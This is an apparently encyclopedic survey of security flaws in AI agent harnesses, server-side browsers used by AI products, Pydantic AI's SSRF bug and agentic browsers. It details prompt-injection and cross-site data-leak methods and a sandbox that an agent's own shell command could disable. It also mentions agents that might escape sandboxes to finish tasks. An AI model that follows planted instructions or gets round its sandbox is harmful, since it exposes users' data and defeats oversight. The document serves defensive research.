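OX Security compared two sessions to rule out the possibility that the agent could write outside its workspace only because the sandbox had never started. The researchers created both sessions on the same machine with the same default settings and gave them the same command, which wrote to a home folder outside the workspace. The write succeeded in the session that had already called the control interface, but the sandbox blocked it in the other. Since the sessions differed only in that earlier call, the call must have removed the restriction.

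The folder's path suggests that the researchers ran the test on Linux. They seem to have based their conclusion about macOS on reading the Seatbelt profile, though the profile strongly supports it. The test also doesn't measure how often a model would run the command because of content it had read. DeepSeek warns in its *Safe Use Policy* that the agent may execute commands embedded in content even when they conflict with its task.

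An agent might also turn off the sandbox without an attacker's help. The TechRadar article discusses two OpenAI models that escaped an evaluation sandbox and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. If a coding agent fails to write a file and has the address of the control interface in its shell, it could try the interface just to finish its work. OX Security reports no such case, but the harness would have treated the request the same way as an attacker's.

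### The reports and the fixed packages

OX Security confirmed the flaw on August 24 and reported it to VulnCheck the same day. According to 凤凰网, code demonstrating the remote attack was public by the next morning, but nobody had observed a real attack.

DeepSeek released version 0.1.2-alpha.1 with a fix on August 27. OX Security repeated its test on August 30 and confirmed that the attack no longer worked, but did not describe what DeepSeek changed.

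The fix took longer to reach people who installed the harness from npm, the public registry of JavaScript packages. OX Security tells users to install 0.1.2-alpha.1 or later, but The Hacker News says the fixed releases on npm start at 0.1.2-alpha.2, so npm users had to wait for another version while attack code was circulating. Agentpedia had advised developers to pin a version for their experiments. Pinning makes results easier to compare, but anyone who did it had to change the version by hand to get the fix.

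Vulnerability databases were even slower. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-82533* (2026) shows that VulnCheck reserved the CVE number on August 29 and published the record on September 8, twelve days after the fix. OSV's *CVE-2026-82533* (2026) lists four affected releases, from 0.1.0-rc.7 to 0.1.1-rc.2, but its affected range also covers all earlier code, including 0.1.0-rc.5, which Agentpedia identifies as the launch version.

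The harness remained popular. *DeepSeek Harness Keeps Uploading Your Sessions After You Turn Telemetry Off*, a personal blog post, reports 853,405 npm downloads in the week of November 3, 2026, and gives the published version as 0.2.2-rc.1.

### Telling the user's requests from the agent's

In OX Security's test, the session log recorded the settings change as the user's own and contained no approval request. The harness could not distinguish requests sent by the dashboard from those sent by the agent's shell, because both used the same interface and neither had to identify itself.

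Someone reading the log in order could still find the agent's command just before the change, since according to Agentpedia the log includes the agent's tool calls and their results. But a search for settings that the agent had changed would have found nothing. Agentpedia also describes the log as append-only, but cautions that this doesn't prove it resists tampering. After the escape, the agent's commands could write to any file the user could, which probably included the log.

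INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a similar flaw in another harness component in *CVE-2026-64651* (2026). The component connects agents to the coding tool OpenCode. On Linux, it accepted requests from any process whose command line contained the path of an approved helper script. Code in the sandbox could add that path to its own command line and then use tools on the host, including ones that look up secrets or deploy software. A caller controls its command line just as it controls its Host header, so neither reliably identifies the caller.

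The table compares four remedies for DeepSeek Harness, assuming that its developers had added only one and built it properly.

| Remedy | Command in the sandbox | Remote caller through a forwarded port |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the connection's address | can still disable the sandbox | can usually still disable the sandbox |
| Separate network namespace | cannot reach the interface | can still disable the sandbox |
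| Secret the sandbox cannot read | cannot use the interface | cannot use the interface |
| Confirmation outside the agent's control | cannot disable the sandbox | cannot disable the sandbox, but can read conversations |

A secret token stops both attacks, but it would have been hard to hide from commands in this sandbox. They could read any file the user could, so they might have found the token in a settings file or in the browser's saved data. NemoClaw can keep its proxy token in a file because the agent's sandbox cannot access it. To keep a token secret, DeepSeek Harness would have had to restrict reads as well as writes, and leave the token out of the information it gave the agent's shell.

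If the agent has legitimate uses for the control interface, the harness can give it a second credential that does not allow changes to the sandbox. The log could then record which credential each caller used, so a reviewer could tell the agent's changes from the user's.

If processes in the sandbox cannot reach the interface, no secret has to be hidden from them. A network namespace can block their access to a port, and a developer can test this by trying to connect from inside the sandbox. A Unix socket would also work, but only if the sandbox hides the socket's file, since a process with read-only access to the file system may still be able to connect. The dashboard runs in a browser, which cannot open a Unix socket, so DeepSeek would have to keep a port for it or replace it with a desktop application.

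Human confirmation protects the settings even when an attacker can send commands to the control interface, as long as the agent cannot answer the prompt itself. The code editor Zed, for example, asks the user before its agent accesses the network or writes outside the sandbox. A confirmation button in DeepSeek Harness's dashboard would be vulnerable because the dashboard sends its commands through the control interface, and a sandboxed command could send the same request. A confirmation window in a separate program would be safer, provided that the sandbox also keeps the agent from controlling the mouse and keyboard.

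DeepSeek advises users to run the harness in a dedicated virtual machine or container with few privileges, and to require human approval for significant changes. The flaw defeated the approval prompts, but a virtual machine would have confined the agent's later commands to what the user had put inside it. To use the dashboard from a browser on the host, the user has to forward its port out of the virtual machine. Forwarding it only to the host's loopback prevents other computers on the network from connecting.

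## Server-side browsers in AI products

The harnesses in the earlier cases ran on the user's own computer. Many people instead use hosted AI products, such as chatbots that search the web, which open web pages in the provider's data centre. An attacker who takes over a browser there gains a foothold on a machine that may serve many customers and have access to the provider's internal systems. Li and Wang's *AI Web Crawler Security White Paper*, a February 2026 report from the Chinese company Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, describes attacks of this kind on several products. A related flaw in Pydantic AI, a framework for building agents, let attackers reach internal addresses without a browser.

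### Why AI products run browsers

A program can download a web page without a browser, but many sites now send a nearly empty page and a script that fills it in. A simple downloader gets only the empty page. *Server-Side Browsers* (Musch, Kirchner and colleagues, 2022) gives this as the reason search engines use real browsers to index the web. AI products have the same problem when they summarise search results, extract data from a site or take a screenshot. Their providers therefore run browsers on servers, usually headless Chrome, and control them with a program.

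Providers often share a pool of server-side browsers among many users, and sometimes among several products. According to Li and Wang, the browsers tend to run continuously in long-lived containers. An attacker who takes over one could alter the pages it loads for other users, and so change what the model tells them.

The browser may also be able to connect to the provider's databases, internal APIs and model servers. In a public cloud, it can often reach the metadata service at 169.254.169.254, where programs on a virtual machine can look up information about that machine. SANS ISC's *Simple Scans for Cloud Metadata Service* notes that some of this information is harmless, such as the machine's region, but that programs can also retrieve credentials for the cloud account.

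An attacker can use a server-side browser for server-side request forgery (SSRF) without exploiting a flaw in the browser itself, by asking the product to summarise or take a screenshot of an internal page. The same-origin policy does not prevent this because the browser opens the internal page directly, so no other site's script has to read it.

The attacker can also exploit a bug in the browser's code. When the product opens a page on the attacker's public website, the page uses the bug to run the attacker's program on the server. Musch and colleagues point out that this attack needs no forged request, because the service is meant to open public pages.

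### Outdated browsers in 2021

Outdated browsers are much easier to exploit, because researchers often publish details of a bug after the browser's developers have fixed it. In March 2021, Musch and colleagues measured how many websites ran outdated browsers on their servers. Their crawler tried to visit 100,000 popular sites and gave each one URLs that pointed to the researchers' server. It put these URLs in forms, in the parameters of web addresses, and in the Referer header, which normally tells a site which page a visitor came from.

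The crawler reached about 79,000 sites, and 4,850 domains sent a request back. Most of these requests came from simple downloaders. The researchers found automated browsers on 254 domains, identifying them by how quickly their requests arrived and by other signs of automation. They worked out each browser's version mainly from the features it supported, since many browsers sent false identifying information.

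On 168 of the 254 domains, the browser was old enough that public exploits for it existed. The most common version was Chrome 84, which was then about eight months old. Desktop Chrome updates itself, but Puppeteer, a popular library for controlling Chrome from a program, is guaranteed to work only with the version it comes with, so an automatic update could break a service without anyone noticing.

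The researchers did not run any exploits, so they could not tell how many of the browsers ran in isolated environments. They measured how many sites neglected updates, and some of those sites may still have been hard to attack.

### Four attacks on unnamed products

Chrome's developers assume that some pages will exploit bugs in its code, so the browser handles web pages in separate processes with few rights. These processes normally cannot open the user's files or start other programs. This sandbox is part of the browser and separate from any container around it. An attacker who exploits a bug in the page-handling code controls only a restricted process and needs a second bug to escape from it. Li and Wang describe such escapes as scarce and expensive.

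Li and Wang tested several AI products that use server-side browsers. The lab presented the research at the Black Hat Europe security conference in 2025, and the white paper describes four cases.

| Filter | What the filter missed | Browser's own sandbox | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of permitted sites | A redirect from a permitted site | Off | Control of the server |
| List of permitted sites for screenshots | Hostile code on the product's own domain | Apparently on | Access to cloud metadata |
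| Removal of script tags | Scripts elsewhere in the page | Not stated | Control of the server |
| Refusal to open the address | A later visit by another system | Off | Control of the server |

In the first case, an AI search product would open only sites on an approved list. Some large search engines on the list use redirect links, which are addresses on their own domains that send visitors to other sites. The researchers submitted a redirect link to their own page. The product accepted the link because it was on the search engine's domain, and the browser followed the redirect. The browser was Chrome 120, for which a suitable exploit was already public.

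The second product had a feature that read and analysed web pages, another that published the analysis at a public link, and a third that took screenshots of permitted sites. The researchers had the reading feature open a page containing hostile code, and the product copied the code into its response. They then published the response and requested a screenshot of it. The screenshot feature accepted the link because it was on the product's own domain. The reading feature used a current browser, but the screenshot feature used an older one with known bugs.

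The researchers ran code in that browser, but the code could not open a file that normally gives a process information about itself, so they concluded that the sandbox was on. They still reached the cloud metadata service through SSRF. A browser has to make network requests to load pages, and its sandbox does not distinguish public websites from internal services. Preventing this requires a network restriction outside the browser.

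The third product opened addresses that users mentioned in a chat. Its developers tried to block JavaScript by removing script tags from each page, but the filter missed scripts attached to events, such as an image failing to load. The browser was Chrome 121. The researchers combined a public exploit with two ways around the V8 sandbox, a barrier inside Chrome's JavaScript engine that protects the rest of the process's memory. The browser's own sandbox is separate and was probably off, because the researchers took control of the server and do not mention a bug that would have let them escape that sandbox.

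In the fourth case, an AI search product refused to open the researchers' address. They left their server running, and three days later it logged visits from the product. An undocumented indexing system, which used Chrome 122, had collected addresses from users' queries and was fetching them in idle periods.

It is hard to judge from these cases how common the problem is. The white paper does not name the products, date the tests, or say how many products resisted attack. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat the tests or check whether the providers fixed the flaws. The researchers say that the affected products have more than a billion users in total, but this figure does not measure how many people's data an attacker could have reached. "Control of the server" is ambiguous. If a browser ran in a container, the exploit would have given the researchers control of only the container, and they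 do not report escaping from one.

The attacks are plausible because they use known techniques against old versions of Chrome. Chrome 120 came out in December 2023, two years before the conference. The vulnerable servers also resemble those that Musch and colleagues found in 2021.

### Why operators turn off the browser's sandbox

On Linux, Chrome builds its sandbox from namespaces and a system call filter, as containers usually do. A process inside a container often lacks permission to create more namespaces. Some container platforms deliberately withhold this permission because it would give attackers more ways to try to escape.

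Chrome then fails to start. Li and Wang found that many teams get past the error by adding the flag `--no-sandbox`, which starts Chrome without its sandbox. The product works normally afterwards, so the team gets no reminder that the protection is missing.

A browser running in a container still needs its own sandbox. The container surrounds the whole browser, while the sandbox separates each page from the browser and from everything else in the container. Without the sandbox, an attacker needs only one bug to run code with all the browser's rights. That code can read access keys stored in the container's environment variables, interfere with pages the browser is loading for other users, and connect to any internal service the container can reach.

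Li and Wang advise operators to change the container's settings and keep the browser's sandbox on. They suggest either using a filter that permits the system calls Chrome needs or giving the container the administrative privilege SYS_ADMIN. The filter is the better choice because SYS_ADMIN covers many operations that Chrome does not need, and an attacker who escaped from the browser's sandbox might be able to use it against the container.

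They also recommend that operators turn off parts of the browser that a server rarely needs. By their count, about 16% of Chrome's high-severity vulnerabilities between 2023 and 2025 involved 3D graphics and the graphics processor, and about 23% involved the compiler that speeds up JavaScript. Turning off both would remove close to 40% of these vulnerabilities, if few of them belong to both groups. A text-extraction service can easily do without graphics acceleration, but pages run more slowly without the compiler.

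### SEChrome

Xuanwu Lab also released SEChrome, an open-source program that restricts what a server-side browser can do after an attacker takes it over. It checks the browser's system calls against lists of permitted files, programs and network operations. If an exploited browser tries to start a program that is not on the list, SEChrome blocks the attempt and reports it.

Operators can use either seccomp or ptrace for monitoring. Seccomp filters system calls inside the kernel. It slowed Chrome by less than 2% in Li and Wang's benchmarks, but it requires the SYS_ADMIN privilege, which some hosting services do not allow. Ptrace, a Linux feature for tracing another process, needs no special privileges. Its slowdown is about 20% according to the white paper, but measurements ranged from 11% for JavaScript to 33% for general browsing tasks. An operator whose container platform does not allow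 Chrome's sandbox may well have to use ptrace.

The lab ran its own tests of SEChrome, using known vulnerabilities in older versions of Chrome, and reports that it stopped every attack. The white paper lists five of these vulnerabilities. In one test, a start-up option had already turned off the vulnerable part of the browser, so that test is not evidence that the monitoring works. In the other four, SEChrome confined the attacker to files or commands on its lists. This is good evidence that SEChrome can stop common exploits from reading private files or starting a shell.

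None of the listed tests involves a request to an internal service. Li and Wang say SEChrome also controls network requests, but a browser must be able to contact many addresses, so this control is harder to design than a list of permitted files. The tests also don't show whether SEChrome would stop an attacker who stays inside the browser and alters other users' pages. Li and Wang present SEChrome as a second layer of defense. Their first layer is a network that lets the browser reach the internet but no internal systems, a file system it can modify only in temporary folders, and ideally a new browser for every task. Network isolation would have blocked the metadata request in the screenshot case with or without SEChrome.

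### How Pydantic AI fetched internal addresses

The same kind of request does not require a browser. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25580* (2026) describes an SSRF flaw in Pydantic AI, a Python framework for building agents and chat applications. The flaw became public on February 6, 2026, has a severity score of 8.6 out of 10, and affects versions from 0.0.26 until the fix in 1.56.0.

The problem was in how Pydantic AI handled attachments. A user of a chat application can attach a file by giving its web address instead of uploading it. Some of the framework's connections to model providers do not pass on such an address for every type of file, so in those cases the framework downloaded the file and gave its contents to the model. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2980* (2026) explains that the download function never checked whether the address was on the public internet.

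An attacker could therefore send a chat message with an attachment that linked to the cloud metadata service. The application's server would request the attachment from inside the cloud provider's network, and the metadata service would respond as it would to any program on that machine. If the response contained credentials, the framework could pass them to the model as the attachment's contents, and the attacker could ask the model to repeat them. The attacker could then use the cloud account from another computer with the server's permissions.

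The server was the confused deputy in this attack, and the model played only a small part. The framework downloaded the attachment before the model saw the message, so training the model to resist injected instructions would not have stopped the request. Changing the metadata service could help more. OSV specifies the first version of Amazon's service, which replies to a plain GET request. The second version requires a token, and an ordinary download does not send the type of request needed to obtain one.

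The flaw affected only applications that accept message history from outsiders, including those that use Pydantic AI's built-in web chat or its adapters for two common chat interfaces. Applications that download only from addresses their developers chose were unaffected. Three days after the disclosure, CISA recorded no exploitation but judged that attackers could automate the attack (MITRE, *CVE-2026-25580*, 2026).

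### Fetching an untrusted address safely

Version 1.56.0 checks an address before downloading from it. OSV lists the checks, which are a good outline for any tool that downloads from addresses supplied by untrusted sources.

The tool first rejects any address that does not begin with http or https. Some download libraries also accept addresses that point to files on the server's disk. Without this check, an attacker might read those files without sending anything over the network.

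The tool then looks up the host name and checks the IP address. The owner of a domain can make its name resolve to any address, including 127.0.0.1, so searching the URL for "localhost" or private IP addresses, as developers sometimes do, doesn't work. A name can also resolve to several addresses, so the tool has to check each one it might use.

The next step is to reject addresses outside the public internet. These include loopback, the ranges that homes and companies use for their own networks, the link-local range (which contains 169.254.169.254), and a range that internet providers use to share addresses among customers. Developers can easily forget this last range, but Alibaba Cloud's metadata service has an address in it. IPv6, the newer addressing system, has its own private ranges.

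After these checks, the tool must connect to the IP address it examined. If it passes the host name to an ordinary download function instead, that function looks up the name again, and an attacker can use DNS rebinding to switch the name to an internal address between the two lookups. According to OSV, looking up the name before the request prevents rebinding, but this is true only if the connection uses the result. The tool should still send the original host name in the Host header and check the site's certificate against that name, or many legitimate downloads will fail.

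The tool has to repeat these checks for every redirect. Otherwise an attacker can supply a public address that passes them and then redirects the tool to an internal one. Pydantic AI now checks every redirect and follows at most ten.

The advisory also offers a workaround for developers who cannot upgrade, but it omits the last two steps and is much less safe than upgrading. The workaround looks up each host name and removes attachments with private addresses before the framework processes the message. However, the framework looks up the name again when it downloads the file, and this second lookup may return a different address. The workaround also cannot check where a redirect leads, and it relies on Python's built-in test for private addresses, which does not cover the range that contains Alibaba Cloud's metadata service.

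Even the new checks needed two repairs. Pydantic AI has an option to allow local addresses, because some applications have a good reason to download from their own network. The developers promised that metadata services would remain blocked with this option on. But the filter did not recognise IPv6 addresses that contain an IPv4 address such as 169.254.169.254, and on some networks a request to one of these reaches the same metadata service.

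OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2978* (2026) describes the first fix, in version 1.99.0, which covered three ways of writing the address. OSV's *CVE-2026-48782* (2026) describes others that it missed. Version 1.102.0 fixed these, and according to Corgea's *CVE-2026-48782*, the filter now extracts the IPv4 address from every standard form before checking it. Both flaws have a severity score of 6.8 and affected only applications that had turned on the local option for addresses an outsider could influence. The second also required an unusual network, so an ordinary cloud server with both IPv4 and IPv6 was not exposed to it in practice.

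This history is a reason not to depend on the filter alone. An operator can give the server's cloud role as few permissions as possible, so that stolen credentials are of little use, and can block the metadata address at the network level if the application does not need it.

Such checks are also harder to apply to a browser. A download tool makes one request at a time, but a page in a browser loads images and scripts from many addresses, and its scripts can send more requests later. The browser does the DNS lookups for all of these addresses itself. Checking only the address the user supplied would repeat the mistake in the redirect case that Li and Wang describe. The operator has to use a proxy or the network itself to enforce the rules on every connection the browser makes. This would not stop a public page from exploiting an old browser, but it would limit what the attacker could reach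 afterwards.

### Instructions that researchers have found on web pages

In the Pydantic AI attack, the attacker was a user of the chat application. Someone without access to an application could try prompt injection by publishing a page with instructions for visiting agents to fetch an internal address. Three of the four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested would fetch an arbitrary address, so the attack is plausible. But surveys of real web pages have so far found mostly other kinds of instructions.

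In March 2026, Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, described twelve cases of web pages containing instructions for AI systems. None involves an internal address. Some pages direct an agent to public payment sites to send money, in one case $5,000. Others tell the agent to delete a database or wipe the computer's files, which could work only if the agent had tools to do so. Others are pranks, such as a request to print the word "cabbage" five million times. Across all the pages Unit 42 detected, the most common aim was to make the model produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%).

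Unit 42 says that attackers are now using the technique in real attacks, but it rates the severity of each case by what the attacker wanted, and its data do not show how often agents followed the attacker's instructions. Zscaler, another security company, ran a small test of an agent with 26 models against two live campaigns. Four models failed to respond appropriately to the first campaign, and two misjudged the website in the second.

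Google and the security company Forcepoint also searched public web pages for indirect prompt injections. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that Google found a 32% increase in malicious examples between November 2025 and February 2026, and that some tried to steal API keys. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, but Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains, which suggests that some attackers share tools.

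These surveys would reveal instructions to visit an internal address if such instructions were common on public pages, but not an attack like the one on Pydantic AI, in which the attacker sends the address straight to the application in a chat message. The operator would have to look for that kind of attack in the server's network logs.

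## Agentic browsers and the loss of separation between sites

An agentic browser has a built-in agent that reads pages and, in many products, clicks, types and opens new pages for the user. Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas are examples, and Google and Anthropic offer similar agents inside Chrome. The agent works in the user's everyday browser, with the cookies of every site where the user is signed in. It can already open the user's mail, so an attacker who misleads it doesn't need a vulnerable local service or an exploit for an old version of Chrome.

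### Why the same-origin policy misses the agent

The same-origin policy restricts scripts but not the user. Someone with a bank site and a recipe site open in two tabs can read both, and the browser won't stop them from copying their bank balance into a form on the recipe site.

An agent uses the browser in the user's place. It reads a bank's page, keeps the text in its conversation history, and can later type it into another site. No script crosses from one origin to the other, so the browser's same-origin policy does not block the transfer. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, point out that an instruction injected into a page works like a script that the policy does not cover. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, conclude that in such browsers the policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to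 prompt injection.

### Trail of Bits' attacks

In January 2026, Trail of Bits described attacks on several agentic browsers. It did not name the browsers because the vendors declined coordinated disclosure, in which researchers and vendors agree on when to publish. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the vendors have fixed the flaws. Trail of Bits also did not report how often the attacks succeeded.

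Trail of Bits divides an agentic browser's surroundings into four trust zones: the chat context, which holds the agent's conversation and local state; the third-party servers that run the model; the browsing origins, one for each site with the user's data; and the external network, which is everything else, including the attacker's pages. Trail of Bits also names four ways data can cross between zones when it should not.

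| Name | Data leaves | Data enters | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | External network | Chat context | The agent reads a hostile document |
| CTX_IN | Browsing origin | Chat context | The agent reads the user's mail |
| REV_CTX_IN | Chat context | Browsing origin | The agent signs the user in to a site |
| CTX_OUT | Chat context | External network | The agent opens an address that contains private data |

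The simplest attack needed only the first of these. The researchers put false statements in a PDF and a gist, a text snippet hosted on GitHub. After reading them, the agent claimed that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon, or recommended a made-up company that supposedly made AI training a hundred times cheaper. The planted text also made the agent give a harmless summary of the document, so the user had little reason to be suspicious.

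Two attacks changed the user's browser data. In one, a page contained a login link for an account the attacker controlled. When the user asked for a summary of the page, the agent opened the link and silently signed the user in to that account, where the user might enter private information. In the other, the agent filled the browsing history with sites the user had never chosen to visit, which could include illegal ones.

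The remaining attacks stole data. The agent sent out parts of the conversation, or worked out the user's location from a search for nearby restaurants. In a test on Instagram, the attacker sent the user a direct message containing instructions for the agent. When the user asked for a summary of the page or of the latest message, the agent followed those instructions and leaked the names of contacts or snippets of other conversations.

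### A cross-site leak, step by step

Suppose a user is signed in to an online service and asks the agent to summarise a gist that an attacker wrote. When the agent loads the gist, the attacker's text moves from the external network into the chat context.

The text contains instructions for the agent to open a page on the service and find the user's name. The browser attaches the user's cookies to the request, so the service returns the user's personal page. The name leaves the service's origin and enters the chat context. If another company runs the model, the name also reaches that company's servers.

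The agent then puts the name in a web address and opens that address. This request sends the name from the chat context to the external network, where the attacker can collect it.

In Trail of Bits' demonstration, the final address was a made-up subdomain of Wikipedia, a site that the agent's safeguards allowed. The computer still has to look up the subdomain through a DNS server, and that query contains the user's name. Anyone who can watch unencrypted DNS traffic along the way can read the name, but most attackers can't. Trail of Bits' other method of getting around the safeguards avoids this problem. The agent searches Google for the stolen data together with some very rare words, and the attacker can then find the search in Google Search Console, which shows site owners which searches turned up their pages.

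### The comparison with XSS and CSRF

Trail of Bits compares most of these attacks to cross-site scripting (XSS), in which an attacker runs hostile code inside a trusted site. In reflected XSS, the code typically arrives in a link and the site copies it into the page. The false statements in the gist reached the agent's answer in a similar way. In persistent XSS, the site stores the code in a post or message, as Instagram stored the attacker's message.

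The comparison with XSS explains the cause well, since in both cases a program treats data as instructions, but it is less useful for prevention. Web developers can prevent much XSS by escaping text, which means converting the characters that a browser would read as code. A language model has no fixed set of such characters to escape.

Trail of Bits also calls the cross-site leak "functionally identical" to CSRF. Both misuse the user's cookies, but the leak is worse because the agent reads the reply and passes it on, while a page that forges a request normally cannot read the reply. The usual CSRF defences are also weaker against an agent. A secret token in a form does not stop an agent that can read the form, and a SameSite cookie probably doesn't either if the agent opens the page directly, as though the user had typed the address.

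### Which browsers are exposed

Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven products on a Mac in late January and early February 2026, using test pages they built on two domains. The table shows whether each agent read content from another origin in a frame (a page embedded inside another page) or in a separate tab.

| Product | Frames from another origin | Tabs from another origin |
|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | no | with permission |
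| ChatGPT Atlas | no | through chat memory |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | yes | no |
| Chrome with Gemini | yes | with permission |
| Claude for Chrome | yes | with permission |
| Edge with Copilot | no | yes |
| Firefox AI Mode | no | no |
| Perplexity Comet | yes | no |

An agent's access to frames makes one attack especially simple. A hostile page embeds a page from a sensitive site and includes an instruction to cover the frame in any summary. When the user asks for a summary, the agent writes it into a form on the hostile page, and the form submits itself. Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out this attack on Atlas in Agent Mode. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet met the preconditions for it, but they did not demonstrate a complete attack on those three products.

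This version of the attack works only if the sensitive site allows other sites to embed it and its cookies work inside the frame, so a bank can prevent it by blocking either. The bank cannot rely on those settings when a hostile advertisement on its own page gets the agent to leak the contents of the surrounding page.

The researchers gave every vendor more than 60 days' notice. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent what the researchers call thoughtful responses. OpenAI declined the report because it lacked a full end-to-end prompt injection attack, although the paper describes its result on Atlas as a full proof of concept. Anthropic and Perplexity had not replied when the paper appeared. On the project page, Roesner and Kohlbrenner advise particular caution with Claude for Chrome, which can insert scripts into pages because it is a browser extension. They consider Brave, Edge and Firefox safer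 but more limited.

Wang and colleagues measured how often injected instructions succeed. In each run of their main test, the agent first handled private data on one site, such as a bank or pharmacy. It then did an ordinary task on a second site, where an attacker had planted an instruction to write that data into the page. Most of the pages were synthetic. Atlas leaked exactly the data the attacker wanted in about two-thirds of 150 runs. Results for BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, varied much more. With the model GPT-5.4 and hand-written injections, it leaked data from a recruitment site to a Reddit page in 3% of runs. When the second page resembled a Google Form, it leaked data in every run for nine of the ten kinds of private site, probably because a request for personal details looks less suspicious in a form than in a Reddit post.

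BrowserOS also moved data between sites without an attacker. When the user asked it to summarise a page containing another site's frame and write the summary into a text box, it copied the frame's data into the box every time. Wang and colleagues count this as a violation, though a user who asks for a summary of everything on the page has arguably authorised it. BrowserOS never leaked data when it visited two injection-free sites one after the other.

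### Forged requests to ChatGPT's memory

An attacker can also target an assistant with ordinary CSRF, without tricking an agent into visiting another site. In October 2025, the browser security company LayerX described a forged request that writes to ChatGPT's memory, which keeps facts about the user for later conversations. If a signed-in user opens a hostile page, ChatGPT stores the attacker's instructions as though they were the user's.

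The attack works in any browser, but LayerX considers Atlas users more exposed because Atlas signs them in to ChatGPT by default. The memory belongs to the account, so the planted instructions also affect the user's conversations on other devices.

LayerX overstates the result when it says the attack can "execute remote code". In its example, the user asks ChatGPT to write a program, and ChatGPT adds lines that download code from the attacker's server. The user still has to run that program, and ChatGPT's answer included a warning, though it was easy to miss. LayerX withheld the technical details, so it is unclear why the usual CSRF defences did not stop the request. It reported the flaw to OpenAI, but its account includes no response from the company. Limits on the agent would not help because the agent does not send the forged request, so the fix would have to be in ChatGPT's web service.

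### Separate sessions for the agent

A filter that recognises injected text would be the least disruptive defence against misled agents, but Wang and colleagues tested five and found none reliable. WebSentinel missed at most 1% of hostile pages in each category but flagged 6% to 44% of clean ones. BrowseSafe missed 41% to 64% of hostile pages.

Trail of Bits recommends running the agent's tools in a separate browser session without the user's cookies, history or stored data. In the cross-site leak, the service would then return its public login page instead of the user's personal page. The agent also couldn't sign the user's own browser in to an attacker's account. However, the agent could still read false information and leak the conversation.

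An agent without access to the user's accounts cannot answer mail or reorder groceries. Trail of Bits suggests letting the user sign in again inside the agent's session when a task needs it, which exposes only the accounts the user chooses. Fortune (2025) reports that Atlas has a "logged out mode" in which the agent acts without account credentials. This is a sensible default for research and price comparisons, which need no account. No comparable figures exist for how many everyday tasks logged out mode rules out.

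### Limits on the sites a task may combine

Trail of Bits' longer-term proposal extends the same-origin policy to the conversation. The browser keeps a list of every origin whose content has entered the conversation. While the list is empty, the agent may send requests anywhere. Once it contains one origin, the agent may contact only that origin. Once it contains two, the agent may send no requests. The cross-site leak would fail at its second step, because loading the gist would have put GitHub on the list and the agent could no longer open the user's other service.

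Trail of Bits calls this approach flexible, but it would prevent much of what people want from an agent. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) gives the example of collecting ingredients on one site and filling a shopping cart on another. Under Trail of Bits' rule, the agent could read the recipe but not open the shopping site. Trail of Bits has not published a test of the rule.

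Parker, of Google's Chrome security team, describes a looser design called Agent Origin Sets. For each task, a component that does not see web content decides which origins are relevant. The agent may only read some of these origins, but may also click and type on others. The browser does not show the agent frames from any other origin. It also lets the agent open model-generated addresses only if they are known and public, which should block addresses that contain stolen data.

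This design allows the recipe task, but it also allows leaks between any two sites that a task needs. If the user asks the agent to read an email and fill in a form, a hostile form may still obtain other text from the email. Google first shipped a simpler version that tracked only the origins where the agent was allowed to act. This may be why Roesner and Kohlbrenner found Chrome's agent reading frames from other origins about two months after Parker's article. Parker gives no figures for how often the system blocks attacks or legitimate tasks.

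*ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) restricts individual requests instead of whole sites. A website publishes a map of what each kind of request does, such as reading or deleting a message, and the sandbox blocks requests that the current task's policy does not permit. The sandbox works with any agent because every action on a site's data eventually becomes a request. Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) object in *SPIDES* that ceLLMate doesn't track what influenced a permitted request. For example, if the task allows the agent to send a message, a hostile page might still influence the message's content.

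### Confirmation before the agent acts

Wang and colleagues' own defence, SOPGuard, labels everything the agent reads with its origin. When the agent writes something new, such as a summary, the model identifies which earlier texts the new text came from, and the new text receives their labels. If the agent then tries to type text into a site with a different origin, SOPGuard stops and prompts the user for approval.

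SOPGuard reduced the rate of unauthorised transfers in the researchers' benchmark to zero. It caused no statistically detectable loss of usefulness on four sets of tasks, which took about 2% to 6% longer. However, the model assigns some of the labels after reading the hostile page. Attacks designed to confuse the labelling succeeded slightly more often than the original ones, and the researchers acknowledge that stronger attacks may be possible. They did not test whether real users would refuse the right requests.

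According to Parker, Chrome's agent has to ask the user before it opens certain banking or medical sites or signs in with a saved password, and it tries to ask before making purchases or sending messages. A separate model, which has no access to the page's text, checks each proposed action against the user's goal. Fortune describes a "Watch Mode" in Atlas, meant to keep the user aware of the agent's actions on sensitive sites.

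Confirmation prompts work best when they are rare and easy to judge. Trail of Bits considered showing users the exact text the model receives, but expects that people would approve long documents without reading them.

### Labels for parts of a page

Zverev and colleagues argue that origins are the wrong unit for an agent. In one of their tests, an injected direct message told the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into the user's public profile on the same social network. SOPGuard did not ask for approval because the data never left the site, and the attack succeeded in all 25 runs. In another test, a harmless price comparison between two sites, SOPGuard asked for approval in every run, although the task required the agent to carry a product name from one site to the other.

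Trail of Bits' rule would also fail to block the first attack, because it allows requests to a single origin. It would block the company's Instagram attack if the agent sent the data to an outside server, but not if it used Instagram's own chat.

In SPIDES, Zverev and colleagues' alternative, website operators label parts of their pages to show whether they vouch for the content and which sites may receive it. The harness replaces strangers' text and private data with placeholders before the model sees the page. A second model, which has no tools, can process the hidden text. If the main agent needs to read a stranger's text directly, the harness reveals it, but from then on asks the user before the agent clicks or submits anything on a trusted site. In the recovery-email attack, the agent could type the address into the profile but could not save the change.

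The researchers compared SPIDES with SOPGuard and with UCM, an earlier defence that hides user-generated text and lets a second model answer only narrow questions about it. They used 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks across 28 artificial websites. The ranges cover five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5–95.7% | 58.2–91.1% |
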